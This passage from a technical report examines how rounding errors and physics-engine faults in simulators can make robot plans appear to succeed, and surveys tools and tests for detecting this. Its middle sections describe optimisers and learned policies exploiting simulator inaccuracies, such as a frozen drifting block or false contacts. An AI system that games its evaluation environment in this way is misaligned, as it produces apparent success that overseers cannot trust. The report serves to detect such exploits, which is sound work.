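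Even when a shadow exists, it may not be typical. Doubling a number and dropping the whole part involves no rounding in binary64, because doubling only moves the bits one place to the left. If this is repeated from a starting number between 0.5 and 1, the result reaches 0 within 53 steps and stays there. This path is exact, but almost every real number in that range gives a path that never settles. *A Conjecture about Molecular Dynamics* raises the related concern that averages over many runs would be wrong, even if every run had a shadow, if the shadows' starting points were biased, for example towards particles that drift left.

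If a plan's computed trajectory has a shadow, the plan succeeds in exact arithmetic from some nearby starting state, though perhaps not from the stated one. The stopped clock has no shadow, because in exact arithmetic the clock advances from every starting state. A shadow therefore distinguishes a plan that is merely chaotic from one that exploits rounding, but there is no practical way to test for a shadow in a robot simulator.

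### The test on three-star systems

The fullest comparison of ordinary and higher-precision runs comes from astronomy. Three or more stars that attract one another usually move chaotically. Astronomers have generally accepted that individual simulations of them are wrong but that the statistics of many simulations are right. Boekholt and Portegies Zwart (2014), in *On the Reliability of N-body Simulations*, tested this with Brutus, a program that can use any number of bits and also control the error from its time steps. For each system they proceeded as follows:

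1. They ran it with 56 bits and a time-step tolerance of 10⁻⁶.
2. They repeated the run with more bits until two successive runs agreed to about three decimal places throughout.
3. They made the tolerance 100 times stricter and repeated step 2.
4. They stopped when the results for two successive tolerances also agreed.

They measured agreement by the root-mean-square difference over all 6N position and velocity coordinates of the N stars, and called the final result a converged solution. The converged solution removes both time-step error and rounding error, so comparing it with the ordinary run does not isolate the effect of rounding, whereas a higher-precision re-run with the same time step would. Time-step error was larger than rounding error in most of their systems.

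Researchers generated 10,000 starting states for each of four kinds of three-star system and ran them until one star escaped and the other two orbited each other as a binary. They compared the converged solutions with those of a standard binary64 program. At best, 40 to 70 per cent of the binary64 runs were accurate, depending on the kind of system. Shorter time steps stopped helping once the extra steps added too much rounding error.

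In some of the inaccurate runs, a different star escaped, which is the kind of change in outcome that matters for a plan. When the stars had equal masses and the coordinates had become inaccurate, the wrong star escaped about as often as the right one. The eccentricity of the final binary's orbit was also unpredictable. If the converged value was 0.6, an inaccurate run could give any value between 0 and 1.

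The statistics were much more reliable. Boekholt and Portegies Zwart found no significant differences in the distributions of lifetimes, escape speeds, orbit sizes and eccentricities, as long as the time steps were reasonably short and runs in which the total energy changed by more than 10 per cent were excluded. A few such runs were enough to bias the average orbit size. A tester could apply a similar energy check to rollouts, allowing for the energy that motors add and friction removes.

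A simulation can conserve energy well and still compute an inaccurate path. In a test with 16 stars, successive solutions began to agree only when the energy was constant to about one part in 10³⁴. The error grew by a factor of about 10¹⁰ within three time units, probably because a tight binary was interacting with the stars around it.

The comparison covered only systems that broke up within about 180 crossing times (a crossing time is roughly how long a star takes to cross the system), which left out about 40 per cent of the systems in one group and 10 per cent in another. Boekholt and Portegies Zwart mention Urminsky's study of a different three-body problem, in which precision did change the average lifetime. They suggest that their own runs may have been too short to show such an effect.

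### Later work on gravity

Later studies support the main result, with some caveats. In *Numerical verification of the microscopic time reversibility of Newton's equations of motion*, Portegies Zwart and Boekholt (2018) ran a well-known three-body problem forwards, reversed every velocity and ran it back. With 136-bit arithmetic and a strict enough tolerance, the bodies returned to their starting positions. During the forward run, the time for an error to grow 2.7-fold fell abruptly from 28.9 to 2.1 time units, possibly because of a close encounter. Extrapolating from the growth rate at the start of a rollout can therefore badly overestimate how long the rest will stay accurate.

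Running a simulation backwards to check that it returns to its starting state can mislead. One program based on whole-number arithmetic returned there exactly even though it had not resolved the close encounters accurately. The test does not work for robot simulators with friction or inelastic collisions, because those processes lose energy.

Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen (2020), in *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length*, applied the reversal test to 1,212 systems that started at rest. At an accuracy close to binary64, about half failed to return to their starting positions. Their fitted formula implies that halving this fraction takes about ten more decimal digits. The lifetimes of individual systems changed with accuracy, but the distribution of lifetimes did not change detectably between tolerances of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷⁰.

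Some starting states are much less sensitive to small errors than others. *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* (2024) finds regions among the chaotic ones where microscopic changes in position don't change the large-scale outcome. A plan's starting states may also include both kinds, which is another reason to test more than one.

Low precision can also create chaos that the real system does not have. In *Validating direct solvers for Newton's gravitational N-body problem*, Portegies Zwart (2026) simulated a binary star orbiting the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. Successive positions of the black hole lay on a smooth curve in the converged solution, but in binary32 they were scattered as if its motion were chaotic. In the three-body problem from the reversal test, binary32 never kept the energy error below 1 per cent, however short the time step.

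He distinguishes acceptable errors, which move a run to another outcome the system could have had, from bad ones, which stop the runs from representing the system's real range of outcomes. He also warns that researchers rarely check whether averaging over many runs is valid. For plans, this distinction matters more than whether two paths agree. If binary32 makes impossible a failure that is common in the real system, thousands of binary32 runs will still give a misleading success rate.

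*Speeding up the GENGA N-body integrator on consumer-grade graphics cards* (2023) compares planet-formation simulations that calculated long-range forces in binary32 with ones that used binary64, and finds that the two sets evolved similarly, allowing for chance differences between runs.

### Measurements on robots and vehicles

Studies of robot simulators usually report differences in position or overall success rates. *mjorbit* (2026), a simulator for robots in space, gives one of the clearest comparisons of precision. Over half an orbit, its binary64 version stayed within about 10⁻⁷ m of an established simulator, while its binary32 version was off by about 10⁻³ m. A faster but cruder integration method drifted by about a metre at either precision, so changing the precision alone would not have revealed that error.

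Precision also affects training methods that calculate a gradient, which measures how small changes in the actions affect the result. In an experiment in *Same Physics, Different Gradients*, small changes in the simulated states substantially altered the direction of a binary32 gradient after about 80 steps. The gradient's size looked normal, so checking size alone would have missed the problem. The report recommends comparing the gradient with one calculated at higher precision.

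In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) tested the driving simulator CARLA, which runs on a game engine. In initial tests, 997 of 1,000 repeats agreed almost exactly, but three differed by more than about 10 cm. At that rate, a set of 100 repeats would include no such outlier 74 per cent of the time. They then ran six traffic scenarios 1,000 times each. The positions varied most when a car hit a pedestrian, with a standard deviation of up to 59 cm. The variation stayed below 1 cm when they ignored everything after a collision and kept the computer's load at 75 per cent or less.

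Chance and colleagues list several possible causes of such variation, including how the computer schedules parallel work. They note that rounding gives the same result every time if the program, hardware and order of operations stay the same. Their experiment is therefore evidence that collisions magnify small differences, but not that rounding caused those differences.

Overall success rates seem fairly stable. *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, reports that the standard deviation of success rates across GPUs was at most 1.1 percentage points. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran 10,000 rollouts per policy on a widely used benchmark with newly drawn starting states. Success rates changed by less than a percentage point, within the noise from rollouts that do not repeat exactly.

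The success rate can stay the same even when many individual outcomes change, as when 10 episodes in 100 go from success to failure and 10 others go from failure to success. These changes may be acceptable when comparing policies, but they matter a great deal to someone who wants to use one particular plan.

The distribution of results can be realistic even when individual runs disagree. In the test with the ball and 27 cubes, Zhang and colleagues compared the simulators with 16 trials on a real ramp. ManiSkill, one of the two simulators whose copies disagreed by more than 4 cm, came closest to the real spread of cube positions, with an average discrepancy of 2.5 cm. MJX, which repeated itself exactly, came second with 4.0 cm.

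No published study appears to have run the same policies from the same starting states in binary32 and binary64 and counted how many outcomes changed. It is therefore unknown how often precision alone determines whether a policy succeeds, and the frequency probably varies widely between tasks.

### Neural networks in 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic

More direct measurements exist for language models, which often run in BF16, a 16-bit format with 8 significant bits. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and in greedy decoding, the simplest method, it always picks the most probable one. When the top two tokens are almost equally probable, rounding can determine which one it picks, and everything it writes afterwards may change.

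*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes an experiment that ran a small model, TinyLlama, with the same stored weights but different arithmetic. All repeated BF16 runs gave identical outputs, but the BF16 and binary32 outputs agreed in only 42 per cent of cases. The results were repeatable but still depended on rounding, as can happen with a deterministic physics simulator.

The changes can affect whether the model gets the right answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size (the number of inputs processed together). On a set of competition mathematics problems, the standard deviation of one model's accuracy was up to 9 per cent in BF16 and almost zero in binary32. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) warns that an overall score can hide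 changes in individual answers, as robot success rates can.

Extra precision probably helps language models so much because choosing a token discards most small errors. Rounding matters only when two tokens are so nearly tied that it changes which one is chosen. Binary32 has 16 more significant bits than BF16, so its rounding errors are about 65,000 times smaller, and ties this close should be rarer by a similar factor.

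A learned simulator that predicts positions and velocities has no such step. It feeds its small errors back into the next prediction, where they can grow. If the motion it has learned is chaotic with λ = 1 per second, those 16 extra bits keep its path accurate for only about 11 s longer.

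## False negatives: when every re-run agrees on a wrong outcome

In a false negative, every re-run agrees with the nominal run and the plan passes, although it would have failed in exact arithmetic. Unlike disagreement between re-runs of a chaotic rollout, this gives the tester no sign that anything needs checking. Most of the worked examples come from William Kahan, who collected calculations that defeat one rounding test or another.

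### Muller's recurrence

Around 1980, Jean-Michel Muller contrived a recurrence, a rule that computes each number from the previous ones. *How Futile are Mindless Assessments of Roundoff in Floating-Point Computation?* uses a slightly modified version:

x(n+1) = 108 − (815 − 1500/x(n−1)) / x(n), with x(0) = 4 and x(1) = 4.25.

In exact arithmetic the values approach 5. Kahan ran it with 53 and with 64 significant bits, and both runs settled on 100.

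| Step | Exact | 53 bits | 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8557 | 4.8557 | 4.8557 |
| 10 | 4.98798 | 4.98791 | 4.98798 |
| 14 | 4.998 | −7.817 | 5.000 |
| 15 | 4.999 | 168.939 | 5.028 |
| 17 | 5.000 | 100.100 | 15.421 |
| 20 | 5.000 | 100.000 | 99.904 |
| 80 | 5.000 | 100 | 100 |

If a plan succeeded whenever x(80) was above 50, both runs would call it a success and exact arithmetic would call it a failure.

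To see why, write x(n) as a ratio y(n+1)/y(n). The rule becomes y(n+2) = 108·y(n+1) − 815·y(n) + 1500·y(n−1), whose solutions are combinations of powers of the roots of

z³ − 108z² + 815z − 1500 = (z − 3)(z − 5)(z − 100).

Hence

x(n) = (a·3^(n+1) + b·5^(n+1) + c·100^(n+1)) / (a·3^n + b·5^n + c·100^n).

The starting values 4 and 4.25 correspond to a = b = 1 and c = 0. With no 100^n term, the 5^n term dominates and the ratio tends to 5. The first rounding error makes c nonzero, about −7 × 10⁻²⁰ in the 53-bit run. Each step multiplies the 100^n term by 20 relative to the 5^n term, so by step 15 it is the larger of the two, and the ratio tends to 100. The sign of c changes the intermediate values but not the limit, so random rounding also ends at 100, as does rounding everything up or down.

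More precision only delays the change. The error grows by a factor of about 20 per step, which uses up about 4.3 bits, so x(80) needs rather more than 344 bits. A 113-bit run departs from the correct values at about step 28, and a 200-bit run at about step 49. A tester who tried 24, 53, 113 and 200 bits would get 100 every time, and only a run at 400 bits would give 5. Herbgrind's default of 1,000 bits would be enough for about 230 steps.

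The problem does show in the intermediate values. At step 15 the two runs differ by more than 160, although their final values agree perfectly. Kahan counts the recurrence among the successes of directed rounding because directed rounding changes these intermediate values. But a difference in intermediate values does not prove that the final result is wrong. Kahan notes that QR iteration, a standard method for finding the eigenvalues of a matrix, routinely produces very different intermediate numbers and still finishes with accurate answers.

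Small changes to the starting values do not reveal the error either. Apart from the pair 3 and 3, the exact limit is 5 if x(1) = 8 − 15/x(0) and 100 otherwise. Starting one step later, from 4.25 and 76/17, should also give 5, but 76/17 has no exact binary form, and 100 is the correct limit for the number that the computer stores instead.

A physical system would therefore almost certainly end at 100, just as a real pencil never stays balanced on its tip. Failing to flag the 100 counts as a false negative, but a plan that relied on that result would probably work. The false negative matters if the starting numbers are exact by definition, such as counts or numbers set by the rules of a game.

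### What CADNA reports

CADNA's developers use Muller's original version, which has roots 5, 6 and 100 and an intended limit of 6. In Jézéquel and Chesneaux's binary64 test, CADNA printed fewer and fewer digits until steps 14 to 16, where it found no reliable digits. At step 17 it printed 0.9 × 10², and by step 25 it was printing eleven digits of a number close to 100. It also logged seven unstable divisions and two unstable multiplications, and gave its critical warning that the results were not guaranteed.

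Separate random runs would have agreed on 100 without any warning, so this is a case where running the copies in lockstep helps.

Ordinary binary64 runs of the same sequence also disagree only in the middle. At step 17, Jézéquel and Chesneaux got 94.7, while the *Numerical examples* page on CADNA's website lists −507.3. At step 25, both runs were within a millionth of 100.

In *Stochastic Arithmetic in Multiprecision*, Graillat, Jézéquel and colleagues (2011) repeated the test with SAM, a version of CADNA that works at any precision. With 100 bits, the stretch without reliable digits moved to steps 25 to 28. SAM then printed 30 digits of the wrong limit at step 52, again with a critical warning. A tester who looked only at the digits would have thought the extra precision made the answer more trustworthy.

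Random rounding can also detect an error that extra precision misses. Graillat and colleagues returned to Siegfried Rump's formula, for which CADNA had printed @.0. Its true value is −0.827, but single, double and extended precision all gave 1.1726. Two terms of about 8 × 10³⁶ in magnitude should add up to −2, but in each format they cancelled to zero. SAM's three randomly rounded copies differed widely at 53 bits, and SAM reported no reliable digits at any precision below 122 bits.

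### A function that is wrong at almost every precision

Kahan's function G equals 1 for every real number x. A program computes it in three steps:

- Q(x) = |x − √(x² + 1)| − 1/(x + √(x² + 1))
- T(z) = 1 if z = 0, and otherwise (exp(z) − 1)/z
- G(x) = T(Q(x)²)

The two parts of Q are algebraically equal, so in exact arithmetic Q is zero and T returns 1. In floating-point arithmetic, Q is usually a tiny rounding error. For x = 10 in binary64, Q is at most about 10⁻¹⁵, so z is at most about 10⁻³⁰. The exponential of z then rounds to exactly 1, the subtraction gives 0, and G is 0.

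Kahan evaluated G at every whole number from 1 to 9,999. In binary32, only 1, 7 and 2,048 gave the right answer. No input did in binary64, in a 64-bit format, or in an algebra program set to 84 decimal digits. With more digits, Q becomes smaller, and z, which is Q squared, shrinks twice as fast on a logarithmic scale. At any ample precision, z is therefore far too small to affect exp(z).

Directed rounding exposes the error if the exponential function respects the rounding mode. Rounding up then turns exp(z) into the next number above 1, and subtracting 1 and dividing by z gives an enormous result. Kahan found that this usually happens only above a certain input, which was 2 in binary32 but about three million in binary64. Many exponential functions return exactly 1 for any tiny z, in which case every rounding mode may give 0.

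The results of random rounding depend on where the noise is added. Stochastic rounding would change exp(z) from 1 less than once in 10¹⁴ runs, because z is such a small fraction of an ulp. The CESTAC rule would change it half the time if applied to the exponential's result. The input noise that Denis and colleagues offer in Verificarlo would perturb both 1s before the subtraction and leave a difference of about 10⁻¹⁶, and dividing that by z would give a huge number. CADNA might return the right answer, because it would often treat z as a computational zero and take the branch that returns 1.

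Expressions like T occur in simulators. Suppose a block slides at speed v, which drag reduces at a rate k, and the simulator moves it by v·(1 − exp(−kh))/k in each step of length h. If k equals the speed times 0.1 per metre, a block drifting at 0.2 mm/s has kh = 2 × 10⁻⁸ for a step of 0.001 s. In binary32, exp(−kh) rounds to 1 and the block never moves. In exact arithmetic it drifts about 2 cm in 100 s, which could take it out of its target area. Unlike the error in G, this one disappears in binary64, because kh does not shrink when the precision increases.

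### A more typical failure

Kahan gives another example, closer to how rounding usually ruins a calculation. Taking the square root of X 128 times and then squaring the result 128 times should return X. For X = 2, the repeated roots approach 1 until binary64 rounds them to 1, and squaring 1 gives 1. Runs at 24 and 113 bits also return 1, but a run at 200 bits returns 2.

A single run with rounding up exposes the failure, which a thousand runs with random rounding would probably miss. With rounding up, the roots stop at the number just above 1, and the squares grow until they overflow. Rounding down gives 1 again. Random rounding also gives 1 in practically every run, because each further root has about an even chance of dropping to exactly 1, and a run that reaches 1 stays there.

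### Why the runs agree

| Reason for the agreement | Example | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Every error pushes the result the same way | Muller's recurrence | many more bits, or CADNA's warnings |
| There are too few random runs | three runs of a plan that rarely flips | more runs |
| One or two roundings decide the result | Kahan's pair of linear equations | directed rounding, or more runs with new seeds |
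| The tool leaves some code unperturbed | the drifting block, if the tool skips exp | higher precision throughout, with a suitable library |
| The success test looks only where the runs agree | x(80) | intermediate values |

Sohier and colleagues distinguish sampling errors, which come from having too few runs, from model errors, which arise when random rounding fails to reproduce what real rounding does. More runs reduce only the sampling errors, so sixty runs of Muller's recurrence would agree on the wrong limit of 100 just as closely as three runs would.

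Even when one rounding decides the outcome, the number of runs needed depends on the rounding rule. If the exact result lies a thousandth of the way from one floating-point number to the next, stochastic rounding picks the further number in one run out of 1,000. There is a 94 per cent chance that none of 59 runs would pick it. A CESTAC tool would pick it in half the runs, and either rounding up or rounding down would always pick it. This is a reason to run one rollout in each directed mode even after many stochastic ones.

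Unperturbed code is easy to overlook. A tool that inserts noise while compiling the simulator does not affect a prebuilt mathematics library or a GPU routine that it does not compile. Switching the processor's rounding mode affects most precompiled code on that processor, but not work sent to the GPU. Kahan recommends shielding trusted library functions from altered rounding, except perhaps in their last operation. This prevents false alarms, but it also hides genuine faults. For over a decade, MATLAB's built-in log2 function lost most of its correct digits for inputs just above 1. Users could not read its code, but altered rounding would have exposed the fault. At the smallest representable number above 1, log2(x)/(x − 1) was 1.5 with ordinary rounding, 2 with rounding up and 0.5 with rounding down, while the true value is 1.4427.

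If the success test hides the change, the tester can use a debugging procedure proposed by Kahan, which saves the program's state at several stages of the ordinary run and completes the run from each one at higher precision. If two neighbouring stages lead to different final results, something harmful happened between them. For Muller's recurrence at 400 bits, the original starting values would lead to 5 and every later stage to 100, which places the fault in the first rounded step. At 106 bits, all the stages would lead to 100, so the method would miss the fault. Kahan warns that even this method can fail on his most contrived examples.

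### Exploits that are not rounding errors

A plan can also succeed through a fault that no rounding test is designed to detect, such as the time-step errors that propelled the twitching swimmers in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. Higher precision only reproduces such errors more faithfully. If a rounding test passes such a plan, the result is technically correct because the plan's success does not depend on rounding, but it is not evidence that the plan is sound.

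*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces one such fault from the physics code to robot benchmark results. In one episode, the policy LingBot-VA places a can in a basket and lets go. The physics engine PhysX suddenly reports that the can is deep inside the basket's wall and pushes it out in one 4-millisecond step. The can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 m/s, it flies out of the basket, and the benchmark records a failure.

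The overlap does not exist. In this version of PhysX, the routine that measures distances treats a triangle as having no area if the squared length of the cross product of two of its edges, measured in metres, is at most 2⁻²³. That covers any triangle smaller than about 1.7 square centimetres, including pieces of a thin basket wall. In 35 traced episodes, the two parts that supposedly overlapped were typically 15 mm apart. With the threshold from a later version, 2⁻⁴⁶, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, compared with 89 before, and the false contacts disappeared.

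Their tool replays an episode bit for bit, so it reproduces the false contact. A higher-precision re-run with the same threshold would very probably reproduce it too. But the threshold, 2⁻²³, is also the binary32 ulp at 1. If it were defined as the ulp at 1 in the working format, it would shrink to 2⁻⁵² in binary64 and the false contact might vanish. A tester could then wrongly attribute the false contact to rounding when the cause was a badly chosen constant.

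Moving the can slightly does not help much either. The researchers placed it at 300 nearby resting positions without a robot, and PhysX threw it out from 91 per cent of them. When they limited the speed at which the engine separates overlapping bodies to 0.1 m/s, PhysX never threw the can out.

Most of these false contacts turned good placements into failures. However, 19 of LingBot-VA's successful episodes on five container tasks also contained one, and a can that flies up may land back in the basket. A policy could in principle learn to exploit such contacts.

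*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, suggests a check for this wider class of faults that takes little compute. The tester replays a sample of successful runs with a smaller time step, tighter solver tolerances or altered contact parameters, and discards any behaviour that then fails. This complements a rounding test, which changes only the arithmetic, by changing the simulated model. In chaotic tasks, the tester should again compare success rates instead of single runs.

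### Rare failures under optimisation

Kahan concedes that G is atypical and that he contrived it to defeat higher precision. In his experience, extra precision relieves rounding trouble so often that such examples are no reason to avoid it. He also says a random search will almost never find a spike like the one in Muller's recurrence, where the region that leads to 5 is less than 10⁻⁹⁸ wide.

His reassurance concerns programs that people write and inputs that they happen to use. A search for plans chooses its inputs because they score well, so it may reach a rare failure far more often than chance would. This is an inference, but another of Kahan's examples makes it plausible. The function

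1 + x² + log|1 + 3(1 − x)|/80

plunges to minus infinity at x = 4/3. Kahan plotted it at 1,003 evenly spaced points between 0.5 and 2, and the spike did not appear. A random point in that range has about one chance in 60 billion of landing where the dip is deeper than 0.3. Yet suppose that a search looks for low values, moves in steps of 0.001, and halves the step when neither neighbour is lower. From any start between 4/3 and 2, it slides down to the spike and stays there. The spike is so easy to find because the curve slopes towards it from the right.

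Other spikes have no such slope. MATLAB's faulty log2 values occupied a region about 10⁻¹³ wide, and the values outside it showed no sign of the fault. A search that tried a million unrelated inputs would have only about one chance in ten million of hitting it. A learner can find a rounding error only if the reward increases on the way to it or the error is broad enough to find by chance. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) therefore goes too far, for rounding errors, in asserting that reinforcement learning will inevitably exploit even the tiniest inaccuracies in a simulator.

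Experiments show that a learned simulator can be accurate on ordinary inputs but wrong on the inputs that a search selects. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes neural-network simulators that accurately predicted held-out recordings of a walking robot, none of which contained falls. Policies trained in these simulators fell in at most 0.2 per cent of 512 imagined episodes there, but in all 80 episodes in a physics simulator. Their imagined states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of a policy that the model's original developers had trained. The simulators' errors covered a broad region, so the result supports the general concern about search more than the specific one about narrow spikes.

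The drifting block is probably a better model of a rounding exploit than either G or Muller's recurrence. The block freezes at any speed below about 0.3 mm/s, and a policy rewarded for keeping it in place could easily learn to leave it moving that slowly. Re-running the plan in binary64 would reveal the drift. The search chooses the plan but does not write the simulator, so it can find an error that persists at higher precision only if the simulator already contains code that fails there too. Kahan's view that more precision usually helps should therefore hold for most optimised plans.

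The test is less reliable if the optimiser sees its result, because the search can adapt to a binary64 re-run just as it can to fixed rounding seeds. A tester should therefore keep at least one check, such as a run at 200 bits or with another contact solver, out of the search.

No published study appears to have measured how often rounding tests miss a rounding-dependent plan. Sohier and colleagues say that random rounding seems to reproduce floating-point bugs correctly in many cases, but they give no miss rate for plans. The closest measurements are of solver settings. In one basket task, LingBot-VA failed 23 of 90 episodes, and 18 of those 23 succeeded when Zhou and colleagues replayed the same actions with the limit on separation speed. Measuring a miss rate for rounding would require rollouts whose outcomes in exact arithmetic are known for certain, which is realistic for now only if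 the rollouts are short and simple.

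## Tools for existing simulators and what the checks cost

Most of these tests require changing the arithmetic inside an existing simulator, which may have a million lines of code and rely on libraries that only their vendor can recompile. CADNA makes the change in the source code, Verificarlo during compilation, and Verrou while the compiled program runs. The stage at which a tool makes the change determines how much work the test takes to set up and which parts of the simulator it leaves out.

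### From source code to running program

CADNA needs the most preparation because a programmer has to replace the number types throughout the source, and every library that receives those numbers has to accept the new types. Denis and colleagues could not use it on a program that called LAPACK, a standard linear-algebra library, because they would have had to modify LAPACK's source too. A physics engine that passes its equations to an outside library has the same problem.

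Verificarlo extends the LLVM compiler, which translates C, C++ or Fortran into an intermediate language, optimises it and produces machine code. After the optimisation, Verificarlo replaces each floating-point operation with a call to a routine that adds noise. The source stays the same, and the noise goes into the operations that the optimiser left in the program. For the summation routine whose error correction an optimising compiler had deleted, CADNA estimated seven correct digits with or without the optimisation, whereas Verificarlo's estimate fell from 7.3 without it to 5.8 with it. *Verificarlo: Debugging and optimising floating-point calculations* (Chatelain, 2026) describes a version that lets users switch between kinds of noise when they start the program, without recompiling it.

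Verrou, from the French electricity company EDF, needs no source code. It runs the compiled program under Valgrind, which translates machine instructions in small blocks as the program runs, and replaces the floating-point operations with its own during translation. EDF's manual, *Verrou*, demonstrates this on the ordinary Python interpreter. A sum that normally prints 49950.0 printed 49950.00000000023 and 49950.00000000016 in two runs with random rounding. Verrou can also round everything up, down or towards zero. It can't raise the precision, because the compiled program fixes how much memory each number occupies.

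Verrou's option names are easy to misread. The "nearness" option performs stochastic rounding, while "random" follows the CESTAC rule, which raises a false alarm on the sound 60-second plan in the stopped-clock example. Other variants always round the same operation on the same numbers the same way within a run. This prevents some false alarms, for instance when code calculates a distance twice and relies on the answers being identical. But these variants would hide the stopped clock, because adding 0.001 to 32,768 is the same calculation at every step, so if it rounds down once, it rounds down for the rest of the run.

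### Code that the tools miss

Verificarlo cannot perturb a precompiled library. Because of this limit, when Gonzalez-Pepe, Akhaddar and colleagues (2026) compiled PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, with a modified Verificarlo in *Fuzzy PyTorch*, they replaced Intel's closed mathematics library with open-source code they could compile and switched off a second Intel library. A substitute may add numbers in a different order from the original, so anyone who rebuilds a simulator this way should first run it without noise and confirm that the nominal outcome is unchanged.

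Verrou can perturb the rounding in a closed-source library if the library runs on the CPU. Neither tool works on GPU code, and many robot simulators do most of their computation on a GPU. Gonzalez-Pepe and colleagues expect GPU support to be difficult because each manufacturer's hardware needs its own approach. For now, the tester can run the simulator's CPU version, if it has one, but that version may use a different contact solver.

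If a test misses the physics code without raising an error, the plan appears to have passed. Verrou counts the floating-point operations it detects and the share it perturbs, and EDF advises users to keep this report on in case they are testing only a wrapper script. If Verrou reports only a few thousand operations for a rollout with a million contacts, the physics is running where Verrou does not detect it.

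Some routines rely on ordinary rounding and have to keep it. When EDF randomised the rounding inside a standard cosine function, the cosine of 42 sometimes came out as −1.005 instead of −0.400, and no cosine can be below −1. Verrou therefore doesn't perturb the mathematics library by default, though it can substitute a randomly rounded version of its own. Gonzalez-Pepe and colleagues excluded from perturbation PyTorch's exponential and logarithm functions, which gave large errors near zero when perturbed, and the function that finds the position of the largest number in a list.

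Each exclusion removes a source of false alarms, but it also means the tool can miss rounding problems in the excluded code. For example, a tool that skips the exponential function misses the drifting block. A simulator's exclusion list should probably also include the random-number generator, since perturbing it would change the simulated disturbances, and any code that rounds by adding a large constant.

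### Finding the responsible code by bisection

If random rounding changes a plan's outcome, the tester can find the code responsible by perturbing only part of the program at a time. *Verificarlo: Numerical debugger and optimizer* (De Oliveira Castro, 2024) illustrates the search with eight instructions, the seventh of which is faulty. Noise causes a problem in instructions 5 to 8 but not in 1 to 4, then in 7 and 8 but not in 5 and 6, and finally in 7 alone. This method, called delta debugging, can also find faults that appear only when several instructions are perturbed together.

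Verrou automates the search over functions or source lines. The user supplies one script that runs the program and another that checks whether the result is acceptable. For a plan, the second script only has to check that the outcome matches the nominal one.

Verrou's default settings are too lenient for plans that rounding rarely changes. The tool clears a group of functions after five acceptable runs, but a group that changes the outcome in one run out of ten has a 59 per cent chance of passing all five. Requiring 29 runs reduces that chance to 5 per cent. Finding a single faulty function among 3,400 then takes about 12 halvings and tests of at most 24 groups, or up to roughly 700 runs. At 100 s per run, that is up to about 19 hours.

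In *Verrou*, Févotte and Lathuilière (2019) investigated the code_aster test that failed on some computers. They ran 72 tests three times each with random rounding. Of the nine tests whose results they list, eight passed every time, and each test's results shared 9 or 10 digits. The ninth failed all three times, and its results shared only three digits.

They then compared which lines the program executed with ordinary and with random rounding. One function received two numbers, a₁ and a₂, and returned a₁ if they were exactly equal. Otherwise it calculated

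(a₂ − a₁) / (log a₂ − log a₁).

The program called this function 120 times. The two numbers were equal in 13 calls with ordinary rounding but in only 4 with random rounding, so nine more calls used the formula. When a₁ and a₂ differ only by rounding error, both differences in the formula are mostly noise. Bisection also led to a loop that multiplies a matrix by a vector. Comparing executed lines needs only one ordinary run and one random run, so it makes sense to try it before bisection.

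Verrou can also search by time. It uses the lines a program prints as markers and perturbs rounding only in some of the intervals between them. If a simulator prints a line at every step, the search can find the part of the rollout where rounding changes the outcome. Another option searches by the chain of calls that led to each operation, because the same function may be accurate for one caller and inaccurate for another.

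Testing every function separately soon becomes impractical. In *Verificarlo applied to ABINIT*, Chatelain, De Oliveira and colleagues studied ABINIT, a program that calculates the properties of materials from quantum mechanics. Verificarlo made the program 400 times slower. Testing 288 functions at 52 precisions, with 32 runs each, would have taken 479,232 runs. They instead excluded functions that did not affect the result and used a form of noise that needed less computation. Only 88 of about 3,400 functions affected the result, and about a third of those needed fewer than 23 bits of precision.

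### Simulators and policies that are neural networks

A policy is often a neural network, and some simulators are too. *Automated Numerical Stability Analysis of Deep Learning Operators* (Chen, 2026) presents noisefloat, a framework that brings CADNA's approach to PyTorch and runs on GPUs. It stores CADNA's three copies of each number in an array, rounds them after every operation it can intercept, and estimates the reliable digits with the same formula.

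Matrix multiplication needs different treatment because one call to a GPU library performs a huge number of additions that noisefloat can't intercept. The framework runs the whole multiplication once for each copy, first changing the inputs by about one ulp if the copies are still almost identical. Changing the inputs shows how sensitive the product is to them, but it doesn't randomise the rounding inside the multiplication, so a long sum that stagnated there could stagnate in all three copies.

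Chen built stable and unstable versions of common network operations, and noisefloat classified all of them correctly. But the unstable versions were extreme. Several combined small numbers with numbers near 100 million and then cancelled the large part. When Chen put unstable operations into small classifiers for images and news articles, those operations had some of the lowest digit counts, and the three copies agreed less often on the answer. Sometimes an operation lost nearly all its digits without changing the answer, because the winning category was far enough ahead.

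A policy that chooses among a few discrete actions should behave like these classifiers, but one that outputs continuous forces passes every small error into the physics simulation. Chen did not test learned simulators or policies in a control loop. Because noisefloat carries its copies together, it probably shares CADNA's weakness at branches, so a test of outcomes still needs separate runs.

Fuzzy PyTorch provides separate runs, but only on CPUs. Gonzalez-Pepe and colleagues tried it on networks with 1 million to 341 million parameters. With stochastic rounding, it was 8 to 49 times faster than Verrou, mainly because it uses processor instructions that handle several numbers at once. In a network that detects Parkinson's disease from speech, the probabilities had only about four reliable digits, but the classifications barely varied.

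Fuzzy PyTorch's other mode, up-down rounding, is unsuitable for testing plans. It rounds to nearest and then moves the result one ulp up or down at random, even if the operation was exact, so a whole-number counter stored in floating point could go wrong. The mode also keeps the bias of ordinary rounding, because the random moves average zero. In a test that summed 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, the average stayed close to the inaccurate binary32 total, not the binary64 one. The stopped clock would wander only about a second past 32,768 s and never reach the deadline 82 s away, so every random run would repeat the false success.

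### Slowdown, memory and number of runs

Published slowdowns range from a factor of 2 to more than 1,000, depending on the tool and the program. The memory column below gives the minimum memory needed for the program's numbers, based on what each method has to store.

| Method | Workload | Slowdown of one run | Memory | Runs | Source |
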